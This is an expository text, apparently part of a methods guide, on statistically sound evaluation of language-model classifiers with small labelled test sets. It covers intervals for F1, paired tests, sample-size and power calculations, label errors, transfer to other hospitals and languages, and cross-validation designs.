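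The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the items within each group were much less alike in Anglin's study. The correlation within groups was about 0.1 there, while the settings in Bowyer and colleagues' simulation imply an average of about 0.6. A clinic with many patients and a few reports from each is probably closer to Anglin's case. If nearly all the reports come from three doctors, the test set can't show much about how the model would do on a fourth doctor's reports, whichever formula is used.

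### F1 and rare classes

Calculating a 95% interval for F1 needs its own method because F1 isn't a simple proportion of the test items. Bowyer and colleagues recommend counting the four possible outcomes (true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives) and adding one to each count as a uniform prior. A program then draws several thousand plausible sets of proportions from the resulting distribution, calculates F1 for each, and reports the range covering the middle 95% of those F1 values.

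Take the invented adverse-drug system that found 24 of 30 positive sentences and raised 16 false alarms among 120 negative ones. Its F1 is 0.69, and the Bayesian interval runs from 0.54 to 0.79. This is surprisingly wide for a test set of 150 sentences. An approximate formula for the standard error explains it:

standard error of F1 = √(F1 × (1 − F1) × (2 − F1) / (2TP + FP + FN))

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The formula doesn't include the 104 true negatives, so F1 depends only on the other 46 sentences. Adding a thousand sentences that obviously report no adverse effect would make the test set larger without reducing the uncertainty in F1.

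In Anglin's simulations, where 10% of the items were positive, ordinary bootstrap intervals for F1 rarely reached 90% coverage with 30 to 100 items and often fell short of 95% with 100 to 300. Adding one imaginary item to each of the four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives) before resampling brought coverage to about 95% in almost every case.

In the earlier example of 40 test reports, a system that finds six of the eight positives has a recall of 75%, with a Wilson interval from 41% to 93%, so it might be missing most of the positives or hardly any. Precision is also uncertain when the system labels few reports as positive.

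Anglin calculates that a team needs 99 positive items to measure a recall of 90% to within five points at a 90% confidence level, which is lower than the usual 95%. To find that many, the team would have to label about 396 texts if a quarter of them are positive, and nearly 5,000 if 2% are, as with a rare complication. The RareDis test set has 53 symptom mentions, well short of 99.

Macro F1 gives a class with eight test items the same weight as a class with 800, so this uncertainty carries over into the overall score. A few changed answers on the rare class can move that score by several points.

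### Comparing two systems on the same items

Teams usually want to know whether one prompt is better than another. Suppose a zero-shot prompt gets 36 of 50 reports right and a few-shot prompt gets 41, a gain of ten points. The answers to the individual reports fall out like this:

| | Few-shot right | Few-shot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot right | 32 | 4 |
| Zero-shot wrong | 9 | 5 |

Adding the examples corrected nine answers and introduced four errors. McNemar's test uses only these 13 reports, because the other 37, which both prompts got right or both got wrong, can't show which prompt is better. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 13 would be like a fair coin toss. The chance of nine or more heads in 13 tosses is 13.3%. Doubling it to include equally uneven results in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.27. Two equally good prompts would produce a split at least this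 uneven about a quarter of the time, far more often than the conventional limit of 5%.

The exact test is slightly too cautious on small samples. Arawjo recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives a p-value of 0.18 here, which is still not significant.

An interval for the gain is more informative than a p-value. The Bonett-Price interval adds one each to the numbers of corrected and spoiled answers and two to the number of items, then uses the normal formula for paired differences. For this example it runs from −5 to +24 points, so the few-shot prompt might be slightly worse or much better.

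Bowyer and colleagues found that normal and bootstrap intervals had poor coverage on small sets, and they recommend a Bayesian method for paired comparisons also. In Arawjo's later simulations, the Bonett-Price method had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method and ran much faster. Its coverage never fell below 90% in any setting tested, while the Bayesian method got worse above about 125 items. For a team with 50 labelled reports, either method is much better than comparing two averages by eye.

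McNemar's test also assumes independent items. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which presents a language model for Yiddish, applies the test to individual tokens to compare how well two models find the dictionary forms of words. Tokens from the same sentence are not independent, so the p-values are probably somewhat too small.

### How many items a comparison needs

A team can estimate in advance how large a test set it needs to compare a new system with an old one. Let d be the share of items that exactly one of the systems gets right, and let g be the new system's true gain in accuracy. Each item scores +1 if only the new system is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise, and the measured gain is the average score. Each score has variance d − g², which is close to d when the gain is small, so the standard error of the measured gain on n items is about √(d/n).

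For significance at the 5% level, the measured gain has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. If the true gain were exactly that large, bad luck would push the measured gain below the limit half the time. To succeed 80% of the time, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in total:

g = 2.80 × √(d/n), which gives n = 7.85 × d / g²

The chance of detecting a real effect is called the power of a test, and 80% is the customary target. In the example above, 26% of the items changed and the gain was ten points. Detecting a true gain of that size requires 7.85 × 0.26 / 0.10² ≈ 204 items, about four times as many as the team had. For a five-point gain with 15% of items changing, the answer is 7.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 471. These are the approximate numbers for other cases:

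| Items that change | 10-point gain | 5-point gain | 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 310 | 2,000 |
| 15% | 120 | 470 | 2,900 |
| 26% | 200 | 820 | 5,100 |

The exact version of McNemar's test needs somewhat more items. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many items, so most specialised test sets are too small to detect very small improvements.

The smallest gain a test can detect also depends on d, the share of items whose answers change. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies the same formula to systems that answer questions about videos. In one comparison on 200 questions, a new method gained 18 correct answers and lost 17, so the smallest gain the test could reliably detect was 8.3 points. Other changes affected only 2.5% to 7.5% of the answers, and the same 200 questions could detect much smaller gains. Small gains are therefore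 easier to detect between two slight rewordings of a prompt than between two different models. A team can estimate d from its validation items. Card, Henderson and colleagues found in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) that, on a popular reading test, the rate at which pairs of models agreed on validation data predicted their agreement on test data almost perfectly.

A team that has only another system's published accuracy, and not its answer to each item, has to treat the two scores as independent. Detecting a rise from 72% to 82% then takes about 270 items per system instead of 204. Publishing each system's answers would let later researchers avoid needing the extra items.

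As *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) points out, a gap of fewer than six items can never be significant at the 0.05 level under the exact test. If two systems disagree on five items and all five favour the same system, the exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.063, while six out of six gives 0.031. On 50 reports, six items is 12 percentage points, so the ten-point gain in the example could not have been significant, regardless of how many items the systems disagreed on.

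*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* applied this to benchmarks for AI agents. On a benchmark with 48 programming tasks, the limit was 12.5 points, and 80% power required a true gap of 20.7 points. On another with 33 tasks, the limit was 18.2 points, but the best and worst agents were only 15.2 points apart, so the benchmark could not distinguish any two agents.

Dividing a small test set into subgroups makes differences between systems even harder to detect. *PolyRoute* (2026) has 322 test items in twelve languages, or about 26 per language. If two systems differ on a quarter of the items, a comparison within one language needs a 34-point gap at the paper's stricter significance level of 1%. The paper therefore doesn't rank systems by language. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical tests for language models, publishes the smallest detectable difference for each of its benchmarks, which ranges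 from less than one point to nearly nine. A three-point lead can therefore be convincing on one benchmark but too small to detect on another.

Asking each question several times can help when a model's answers vary from run to run. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), taking ten answers per question instead of one reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Repetition reduces only the error due to randomness in the answers. It doesn't reduce the error due to which questions happened to be chosen, and it doesn't help if the model gives the same answer to a question every time.

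### Why weak tests exaggerate

A weak test misses most real improvements and overstates those it finds. If the few-shot prompt is truly ten points better and changes 26% of the answers, the exact test on 50 reports has only about a 20% chance of a significant result. With 13 disagreements (26% of 50), the smallest significant split is 11 to 2, a measured gain of 18 points, so a significant result would overstate the true gain by at least eight points.

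Card and colleagues consider a larger case, in which a new model is two points better than the old one, the models disagree on 10% of the items, and the test set has 500 items. The power is about 25%. A measured gain has to reach roughly 2.8 points to be significant, so significant results overstate the true gain, by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1.

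A weak test can also produce a significant result in the wrong direction, although this is common only when power is very low. If researchers publish only their significant results, the published gains will be too large on average, even if every team analysed its data correctly. A surprisingly large gain from a very small test set therefore deserves more suspicion than a moderate gain from a large one, even when both have the same p-value.

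Card and colleagues found signs that test sets in GLUE, a collection of standard language tasks, can be too small to detect the gains that papers claim. The smallest had 147 items and could reliably detect only gains of about 5.3 points or more, but the gains claimed on it averaged 1.7 points. Most of the papers had not reported a significance test. Card and colleagues estimated that only about half of past claims across the tasks would have been significant.

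### No significant difference is not equality

If few-shot prompting and fine-tuning "did not differ significantly", that doesn't show they work equally well, though a paper may conclude that it does. Almost any two systems will fail to differ significantly if the test set is small enough. In the 50-report example, the result (p = 0.27) is compatible with no gain, but also with a gain of 20 points.

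To show that two systems are about equally good, a team first has to decide how large a difference would matter, say five percentage points. The whole confidence interval for the difference must then lie between −5 and +5. Equivalence testing, the usual procedure, uses a 90% interval, which amounts to one test at the 5% level against each limit. If exactly one system is right on 15% of the items and the true difference is zero, a team needs about 510 items for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

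*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) estimated how many test items are needed to show that a model shrunk to save memory scores within two points of the original. It gives 2,164 items for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 749 for GPQA, a set of science questions. GPQA needs fewer because compression changed only about 5% of its results, compared with 14% on MMLU. Both item counts are probably too low. They match a calculation that gives an 80% chance of passing each of two statistical checks, one that the compressed model is no more than two points worse and one that it is no more than two points better. The model has to pass both, and the chance of that is only about 60%. Raising it to 80% would take about 3,000 items for MMLU and 1,000 for GPQA.

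A team that has to choose a prompt today doesn't need to wait for a statistically significant result. If every share of disagreements in favour of the few-shot prompt was equally plausible before the test, the nine gains and four losses imply a 91% probability that it is the better prompt. That probability is a good reason to use it when the two prompts cost the same and a mistake is easy to reverse, but a poor basis for recommending it to other hospitals in a paper.

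### How often papers report uncertainty

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers, published at leading conferences up to 2024, that introduced or substantially revised a benchmark for language models. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review was not specifically about few-shot prompting, but many few-shot claims depend on such benchmarks. Anglin informally searched for psychology articles that reported precision, recall or F1 for language models and found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

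Medical imaging has a similar record, although its models mostly process pictures rather than text. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 347 papers from a major 2023 conference. More than 80% claimed that a new method outperformed earlier ones. Only 13% of the papers on classifying images, and 10% of those on outlining organs or tumours, tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

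For each paper, they then estimated the probability that the best method was not really better than the runner-up. This probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the outlining papers. It was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the outlining papers. These figures measure how much room for doubt the published results left, not how many of the claims were false.

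The estimates depend on how often two methods are right on the same images, which the papers rarely report. Christodoulou and colleagues used typical values from other datasets and found that using higher or lower values did not change their conclusion. The main cause is that the test sets were small relative to the improvements being measured. In the classification papers, the median improvement in accuracy was one percentage point and the median test set had 500 images. They estimate that showing a one-point improvement requires a test set at least eight times as large.

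## Whether a result carries over to other data

Suppose a system labels 85 of 100 test reports from one hospital correctly, but its true accuracy at a second hospital is 75%. The 95% Wilson interval for the first result runs from 77% to 91%. With 10,000 reports from the first hospital and the same 85% score, the interval would run from 84% to 86%. The larger test measures accuracy at the first hospital more precisely, but it is no better a guide to accuracy at the second.

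Adding more items of the same kind to a test set reduces sampling error, which comes from chance in which items were included. It doesn't reduce systematic differences between the test set and the data the model will be used on, and confidence intervals like those above don't account for these differences.

Testing in more places does help. If accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of τ, and a team tests plenty of items at each of m randomly chosen hospitals, the typical error in predicting accuracy at a new hospital is

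τ × √(1 + 1/m)

If a model's true score varies between hospitals with a standard deviation (τ) of 6 percentage points, the average from the tested hospitals predicts the score at a new hospital with a standard error of 8.5 points after testing at one hospital and 6.6 after testing at five. These figures leave out the sampling error within each hospital. A team that tests at only one hospital can't estimate τ.

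### Another hospital

The clearest test across hospitals comes from Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*. They fine-tuned four medical language models on public US notes to find mentions of problems, tests and treatments. They then tested the models on other US notes and on notes from a hospital network in Pakistan, where six clinicians had labelled 200 notes and the team kept 60 for testing. These are the F1 scores:

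| | US notes | Pakistani notes | Pakistani notes, after fine-tuning on local notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| BioMegatron | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 0.77 | 0.91 | not tested |

GatorTron's 95% interval on the US notes was 0.83 to 0.84, which did not predict its score of 0.58 on the Pakistani notes. The drop can't be explained just by the Pakistani notes being harder, because models fine-tuned on them scored only 0.42 to 0.62 on the US notes. The two sets differed in both the writing and the labellers, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

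GPT-3.5's higher score in Pakistan is weak evidence that prompted models cope better with a new hospital, because its scores were probably calculated differently from those of the other models. GPT-3.5 is the only model whose recall equals its accuracy in every test, which happens when a program averages recall over all labels in proportion to their frequency.

A trained model can also lose its lead when different people write the notes, as BERT did in the seizure study on notes by doctors who were not epilepsy specialists. Few-shot prompts may carry some of the same risk. *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*, which describes a 3-shot system for stroke records, warns that a few examples can't cover every clinician's style or every institution's conventions. Courts have their own language too, and one possible reason for the falling scores in *LAMUS*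 is that generic examples didn't match Texas opinions.

External tests often cover less than the original ones because other hospitals label different things. *Synoptic reporting by summarizing cancer pathology reports using large language models* used 40 cancer notes as outside data, but their labels matched only four of the study's 22 fields, so the other 18 were not tested outside the original data.

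### Another language

In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on reports from the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic. One task, extracting details of soft-tissue tumours, used 300 English and 327 Dutch reports. The best score was 0.76 in English (95% interval 0.73 to 0.79) and 0.70 in Dutch (0.66 to 0.73). The human labellers also agreed less on the Dutch reports (0.68, compared with 0.73 for the English ones), so the Dutch reports may have been harder to label, regardless of how well the models handled Dutch.

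The best prompting method also varied across the 105 combinations of model and task. Prompting with three random examples ranked first among six methods in 28 of them, while zero-shot prompting ranked first in six. The abstract reports a 13% improvement from few-shot prompting, but the detailed results give 5.1%. The 13% figure is for a method that splits the task into a series of smaller questions.

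Language can be hard to separate from the mix of cases. Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, sorted notes from a hospital in Pakistan into six categories, such as hip and spinal complaints. Hip complaints made up 54% of the English and Hindi notes but only 5% of the Punjabi ones, where 56% were spinal. The team therefore tested models on the natural mix and on a balanced set with 1,000 notes per category in each language. These are the F1 scores of a zero-shot DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights:

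| | English | Hindi | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Natural mix | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

The model did worst in Punjabi on the balanced set, which allows a fairer comparison between languages. The mix of categories can't explain why its scores were so much higher on the natural data. The model classified each note separately, so the other notes could not affect its answer. In English, its average recall across the six categories, which should hardly depend on how common each category is, was 26% on the balanced set and 69% on the natural data.

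It is equally unclear why the team's own trained model had an accuracy of 87.9% on the full natural test set but 71.5% on 5,000 notes drawn from it at random. The standard error for a sample of that size is about half a percentage point, so chance can't explain the gap. Until someone finds the cause, the study is poor evidence of how much language or case mix matters.

### A different share of positive cases

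Even a system that works equally well in two places can have very different precision in each. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of negative cases that the system labels negative. If p is the share of cases that are positive,

precision = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Here is what happens in 1,000 cases when both sensitivity and specificity are 90%:

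| Share positive | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 0.64 |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% | 0.26 |

Accuracy is 90% in every row. When 2% of cases are positive, reaching 90% precision would require a specificity of 99.8%, or no more than two false alarms among 980 negative cases. A small test set can't establish that specificity. Even if a system raises no false alarms on 50 negative reports, the Wilson interval for its false-alarm rate extends up to 7%, and at that rate precision would be only about 20%.

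Teams often enrich their test sets with positive cases because random sampling would find few. Duque, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *An integrated approach for rare disease detection and classification*, searched the primary-care notes of 86,343 children in Madrid for the names of rare diseases. Experts then checked the matches for 19 diseases against the children's full medical records. The final dataset has 1,900 cases, of which 1,307 (69%) are positive. Those confirmed cases are about 1.5% of the original group.

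The published scores imply that a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters reported a disease in 761 of the positive cases and 53 of the 593 negative ones. Its precision was about 93%, meaning that share of its alarms were for children who had one of the diseases. If it raised false alarms at the same rate among the roughly 85,000 other children, it would raise about 7,600, and precision would fall to 9%.

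The real figure would probably be higher, because most of the negative cases in the dataset are difficult ones, in which a note mentions a disease that the experts later ruled out. Most notes for children outside the dataset mention no rare disease, but the dataset can't show how much higher the figure would be with those children included. Without fine-tuning, the same model reported a disease in two-thirds of the negative cases.

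### Wrong labels

Suppose system A gets 42 of 50 reports right and system B gets 40. An expert rereads the reports and finds two wrong labels. In both cases, A had matched the wrong label and B had given the right answer. After the correction, A has 40 right and B has 42, which reverses the ranking, because each corrected label moves the gap by two reports, or 4 percentage points.

Random labelling errors are less harmful on average than consistent ones, which can favour whichever system makes the same mistakes as the labellers. If a share ε of yes/no labels is wrong at random, the expected accuracy gap between two systems is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. For example, if 5% of labels are wrong, a ten-point gap is expected to shrink to nine points.

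Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, tested prompts for removing anything that could identify a patient from 100 cancer notes at a Texas children's hospital. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general prompt had an F1 of 0.918. A tailored prompt, which listed the hospital's own kinds of identifiers and gave examples of text to keep, scored lower, at 0.893.

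Many of the tailored prompt's apparent false alarms were local identifiers that the annotators had missed, such as the hospital's initials and the names of its buildings. An expert checked 49 of these and confirmed them all. The team then added 227 missing labels to the 1,531 already in ten of the notes. With the corrected labels, the general prompt's recall on those notes fell from 0.972 to 0.847, while the tailored prompt had a recall of 0.981 and now ranked higher overall.

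The correction probably exaggerates the tailored prompt's advantage. The team chose the ten notes where models and annotators disagreed most, and checked for missing labels only among terms the models had flagged. It had also written the tailored prompt after studying errors on the same 100 notes. Some labels were indeed missing, but a random sample of notes would give a better estimate of their effect.

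Errors matter most when there are few positive cases. In *Large Language Model–Supported Identification of Intellectual Disabilities in Clinical Free-Text Summaries*, Edwards, Pardiñas and colleagues (2025) tested models on 314 summaries about people with severe mental illness. One expert had labelled 29 of them as showing evidence of intellectual disability. The best of 40 automatic set-ups used Flan-T5, a model with 11 billion weights, and one example per label. It found 22 of the 29 and raised no false alarms.

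In a partly separate group of 547 patients, the team compared the manual labels with those from a method in which a person read short extracts chosen by the model. Seven patients were positive only according to the manual labels, and when the team rechecked them, it found no evidence of disability in three. If three of the seven cases that Flan-T5 missed were also labelling errors, its recall would be 85% instead of 76%. The team rechecked only patients on whom the two methods disagreed, so it would have missed any errors the methods shared.

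Edwards and colleagues also used genetic data, which doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the notes. Patients the assisted method marked positive had far more new mutations in genes linked to developmental disorders (odds ratio 29, 95% interval 7 to 107). This supports the classification as a whole, but manual labelling picked out the same four mutations, so the genetic test can't show which method was better.

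### Disagreement between experts

Experts sometimes disagree because the text allows more than one answer. Suppose two experts each give the best answer to 90% of yes/no questions, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. A perfect system would score 90% against either expert's labels. A system that scored 97% must be reproducing some of that expert's mistakes or personal habits.

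Settling disagreements by discussion usually gives better labels, but it makes models harder to compare with people. Spaanderman and colleagues scored models against such agreed labels, then compared those scores with the agreement between individual labellers. On the English tumour reports, the best model scored 0.76 and the labellers 0.73. This doesn't show that the model beat an expert, because an expert can also score higher against agreed labels than against another expert. In the example above, each expert would score 90% against the best answers but only 82% against the other expert. The 0.76 was also the best of 90 combinations of model and prompt.

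Disagreement between human reviewers doesn't explain every low score. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models questions from a US heart registry about 25 patients. Two trained record reviewers agreed on about 98% of the 4,214 answers and disagreed on about 84. Of the models' answers, 87% matched the agreed answer exactly and 9%, or about 380, were wrong. Disagreement can therefore explain at most about a fifth of the models' errors.

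The results for the hardest questions are less clear. Accuracy was 96% on simple questions about drugs and events but 62% on the timing of events. There were only four timing questions, with at most 100 answers in total. Matheson and colleagues did not record agreement by type of question, so the 84 disagreements could include most of the models' errors on timing. Two of the four authors work for the company that ran the study, and the other two advise it.

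Labels can also depend on information missing from the text given to the model. In one note from the Madrid data, the doctor mentions only referring a child for craniosynostosis screening, but the correct label is craniosynostosis because the experts had the complete record. Labellers may also interpret the same text differently. *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms* can reveal such differences because it compares a model's answers on 236 Dutch emergency reports with both researchers' and physicians' labels.

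### A model replaced by its supplier

A commercial supplier may withdraw the model that a team tested or change it without changing its name. The old score then no longer describes the system in use, even though the reports are the same. Palacios and colleagues developed their prompts on Sonnet 4.6 and then tried them on seven other models. Their results suggest how much a prompt's effect can depend on the model.

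Adding the hospital's own identifiers to the prompt raised recall by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.8 but lowered it by 14.1 points for MiniMax M2.5. The complete tailored prompt raised the precision of GPT-oss-120B from 20% to 92%, while Sonnet 4.6 had its highest F1 with the general prompt. Most of these models come from different developers, and successive versions from one developer may differ less, but the experiment is still a good reason to repeat the test after any change of model.

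Comparing the old and new models' answers without labels can't replace that test. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) likewise points out that high agreement between different prompts shows that the output is reproducible, but the answers may all be wrong. A hospital that runs an open model on its own server can avoid unplanned changes to the model.

### When a narrow result is enough

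A team that will use the system only on its own fixed archive doesn't need a result that holds elsewhere. If a hospital has 5,000 old reports and tests the system on 100 drawn at random, the remaining 4,900 differ from the test set only by chance. The confidence interval accounts for that difference, provided that the labels are right and the model stays the same.

The Madrid result could be enough in a similar way if the health service used the model only on cases selected by the same search. The share of positive cases would then probably stay near 69%, and the high precision would be relevant. That precision would be misleading if the service ran the model on every child's notes.

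The argument is weaker for future reports, since new doctors, new forms or an outbreak can change the data within one hospital. It also fails if the team tested only reports that were easy to find or label. A paper that recommends a method to other hospitals needs evidence from other hospitals.

Restricting the system to one hospital doesn't correct wrong labels either. The Texas hospital's test notes were its own, but if it had relied on the original labels, it would have chosen the prompt that left more of its local identifiers in the text.

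## Designing a trustworthy evaluation with few labels

Suppose a hospital team has 3,000 unlabelled case reports and another 150 labelled ones, 30 of which describe an adverse drug effect. The team drew the 150 at random, and each report is about a different patient. It plans to put ten examples in its prompt and wants to know how accurate the system will be.

### Dividing the 150 labels

An even split would put 75 reports in the example pool and 75 in the test set. The team could instead take only the ten reports its prompt needs and test on the other 140. These are the approximate 95% margins if accuracy and recall are both 80%:

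| Examples / test items | Margin for accuracy | Positives in the test set, on average | Margin for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 / 75 | 9 points | 15 | 20 points |
| 10 / 140 | 7 points | 28 | 15 points |

If the team has already settled its instructions and will use the same ten examples in every prompt, the larger test set is clearly better, because an even split would leave 65 labelled reports unused.

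A system that searches a pool for similar examples doesn't need an even split either. The team can use leave-one-out cross-validation, testing each report with the other 149 as its pool. This gives 150 test results, and each test uses almost the same pool as the finished system. The search must skip the report under test and any copies of it. The team must also choose the number of examples and the search method before testing.

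Ten reports chosen at random would include no positive case about one time in ten. Choosing five positives and five negatives avoids this, but leaves 25 positives among the 140 test reports, or 18% instead of 20%. Measured precision would then be slightly too low, which the team can correct by weighting each class back to its original share.

Choosing between handwritten drafts of the instructions also takes labels. The team might use ten reports as examples, 40 for development and 100 for the final test, where the margin of error is eight points. Forty reports are enough to identify a draft that the model badly misreads, but not to reliably rank drafts that perform similarly. In a demonstration by Arawjo, a small model sorted customer support tickets with eight different prompts. The prompt that scored highest on a sample of 20 tickets was not the best one 43% of the time. With intervals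 corrected for the number of comparisons, the worst prompt could be ruled out in only 3% of 20-ticket samples, but in 97% of 80-ticket samples. The samples came from just 120 tickets, which were also used to define the true ranking, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

### Repeated draws of examples

The seven-point margin applies to one fixed prompt. To estimate how well ten random examples usually work, the team can draw ten reports at random for the prompt, test on the other 140, and put the ten back before the next draw. Doing this 20 times takes 2,800 queries but no new labels.

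Suppose, as before, that accuracy varies between prompts with a standard deviation of four points. If we use the score from one draw to estimate the average over all such prompts, the margin of error is about ten points. Averaging 20 draws reduces it to about seven, nearly all of it due to having only 150 reports.

The team should also run the zero-shot prompt on all 150 reports and compare its score with each few-shot prompt's score on the same 140. The 20 differences show how often a random set of examples would have made the system worse. If the team then uses the best of the 20 sets, that set's score will tend to be too high because of selection bias.

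### Why the repeated results are not independent

Any two of the 20 test sets have about 131 of their 140 reports in common, so the spread between the scores mostly reflects the choice of examples. Treating the 2,800 answers as independent would give a margin of error of 1.5 points, less than a quarter of the real one. If the 150 reports happen to be easy, all 20 scores will be too high, and repeating the draws won't reveal it.

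A better interval starts from the reports. The team averages each report's results over all the draws in which it was a test item, which gives 150 averages with a standard deviation s. If τ is the standard deviation between prompts, an approximate standard error is

√(s²/150 + τ²/20)

Ordinary cross-validation divides the reports into groups, called folds, and tests on each in turn. Each report is tested only once, but the results for different folds aren't independent, because a report tested in one fold can be used as an example when testing the others. One wrong label could therefore affect the results for several folds.

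*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) works out the effect exactly for a related procedure that splits the labels in half, uses each half to set a weight for the other, and averages the two results. The variance formula includes an extra term for the dependence between the halves, even though they share no items. This term is never negative and shrinks quickly as the number of labels grows.

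### Choosing a prompt with nested cross-validation

Now suppose the team has six drafts of its instructions. If all six are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, reporting the best score on the 150 reports would overstate accuracy by about three points. Nested cross-validation avoids this by repeating the choice without the reports used for each test:

1. Divide the 150 reports into five folds of 30.
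2. Set one fold aside. Divide the other 120 reports into four smaller folds and test every draft on each of them, with examples from the other three. Choose the draft with the best average.
3. Test the chosen draft on the 30 reports set aside, with examples from the 120.
4. Repeat until each of the five folds has been set aside once, then combine the 150 results.

This takes 3,750 queries. Each report's result comes from a prompt that the team chose without using that report's label. If several reports were about the same patient, they would all have to go in the same fold.

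The five rounds may choose different drafts, so the combined score measures the procedure of choosing among six drafts with 120 labels. The team then runs the selection once more on all 150 reports to get the prompt it will use. That prompt's expected accuracy should be about the same or slightly higher, because the final selection uses more labels.

Nested cross-validation fails if the set-aside reports have influenced the prompt drafts. A program that rewrites instructions can start afresh in each round, but a person who has read all 150 reports will remember them. For handwritten prompts, a fixed test set of 100 reports that the writers never see is safer. The team can still vary the examples by drawing ten at a time from the other 50.

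### How FLEX divides a computing budget

Researchers who build benchmarks face a similar choice between more draws and more test items. Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021), in *FLEX*, designed a benchmark for few-shot methods, many of which fine-tune a model on the examples. It consists of episodes, each with its own small set of examples and its own test set. The computing cost for a dataset is

cost = episodes × (cost of preparing an episode + test items per episode × cost per item)

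Fine-tuning a model for each episode took about 97 seconds on a graphics processor, while each test item took about a tenth of a second. Running many small episodes would therefore use most of the available computing time for training, while running a few large ones would make the result depend heavily on a few sets of training examples.

Bragg and colleagues simulated many combinations of episode count and test items per episode under different limits on computing time. They assumed that true accuracy varied between episodes with a standard deviation of five points. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true average accuracy close to 95% of the time only with more than 60 episodes. Several earlier studies had used one, five or ten. They chose 90 episodes with about 470 test items each, which took 48 hours of processor time. More computing time would have narrowed the intervals only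 slowly.

Prompting requires no training, so it makes sense to run more episodes with fewer test items in each. For example, 3,000 queries, each on a different test item, could be divided into six episodes of 500 items or 60 episodes of 50. At 80% accuracy and with the same variation between episodes as before, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points with six episodes and 1.0 with 60.

The hospital team can't get this benefit in full, because it has only 150 reports to reuse. The simulation assumed that every result came from a new item, which wasn't true even of some FLEX datasets. TREC, for example, has only 500 test questions for all 90 episodes. Bragg and colleagues' few-shot model scored 58.1% on it, with a published margin of 1.6 points. Sampling only 500 questions could by itself justify a margin of up to four points. The published margin is reasonable for the model's average over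 episodes on those 500 questions, but too narrow for its performance on new questions.

The minimum of 60 episodes isn't a general rule. Bragg and colleagues used bootstrap intervals, which tend to be too narrow with few observations. If episode scores roughly follow a bell curve, an interval based on Student's t distribution, which allows for small samples, works with far fewer episodes. But the accuracy of Bragg and colleagues' model varied by more than the assumed five points in 11 of the 12 datasets, which is a reason to run more episodes.

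Other parts of FLEX's design apply to prompting unchanged. FLEX tests every method on the same episodes and makes the individual results available for paired comparisons. It includes a zero-shot test, and the number of examples varies between classes, as it would in a random sample. It provides no validation labels for the test tasks.

### Estimates for small topics

The team may also want to know how well the system does on each class of drug. Suppose ten of its reports concern blood thinners and the system gets five of them right. The score of 50% is very uncertain, and results on the other drugs suggest that 80% would be typical. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, combine the two figures with a method called empirical Bayes:

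estimate = w × topic's own score + (1 − w) × predicted score

w = A / (A + σ²)

Here σ² is the variance in the topic's own score that comes from having few items. A measures how far true topic scores typically lie from their predictions. To estimate A, the method takes the squared gap between score and prediction for each topic, subtracts σ², and averages the results over all topics. If the average is negative, the method sets A to zero.

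For the blood thinners, σ² is 0.5 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.025. If topics typically differ from their predictions by ten percentage points, A is 0.01. The weight w is then 0.29, and the estimate is 71%. With 50 reports and the same score of 50%, w would be 0.67 and the estimate 60%.

Fogliato and colleagues tested the method with four small language models on a range of question sets, including medical ones. They compared its estimates from small samples with accuracy on the full data. Averaged over the datasets, the squared error was about 30% lower than with the topics' own scores and 20% lower than with the predictions alone. With ten items per topic, the typical reduction compared with the topic's own score was 19%, about as much as two extra items per topic would give. With 50 items per topic, it was still 14%.

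The method assumes that other topics are informative about this one. In the experiments, knowing which model was answering and how confident it was helped the predictions most, while the subject of the questions added little. The datasets also had 40 to more than 200 groups, each containing one model's answers on one topic. A team with five classes of drug would estimate A poorly.

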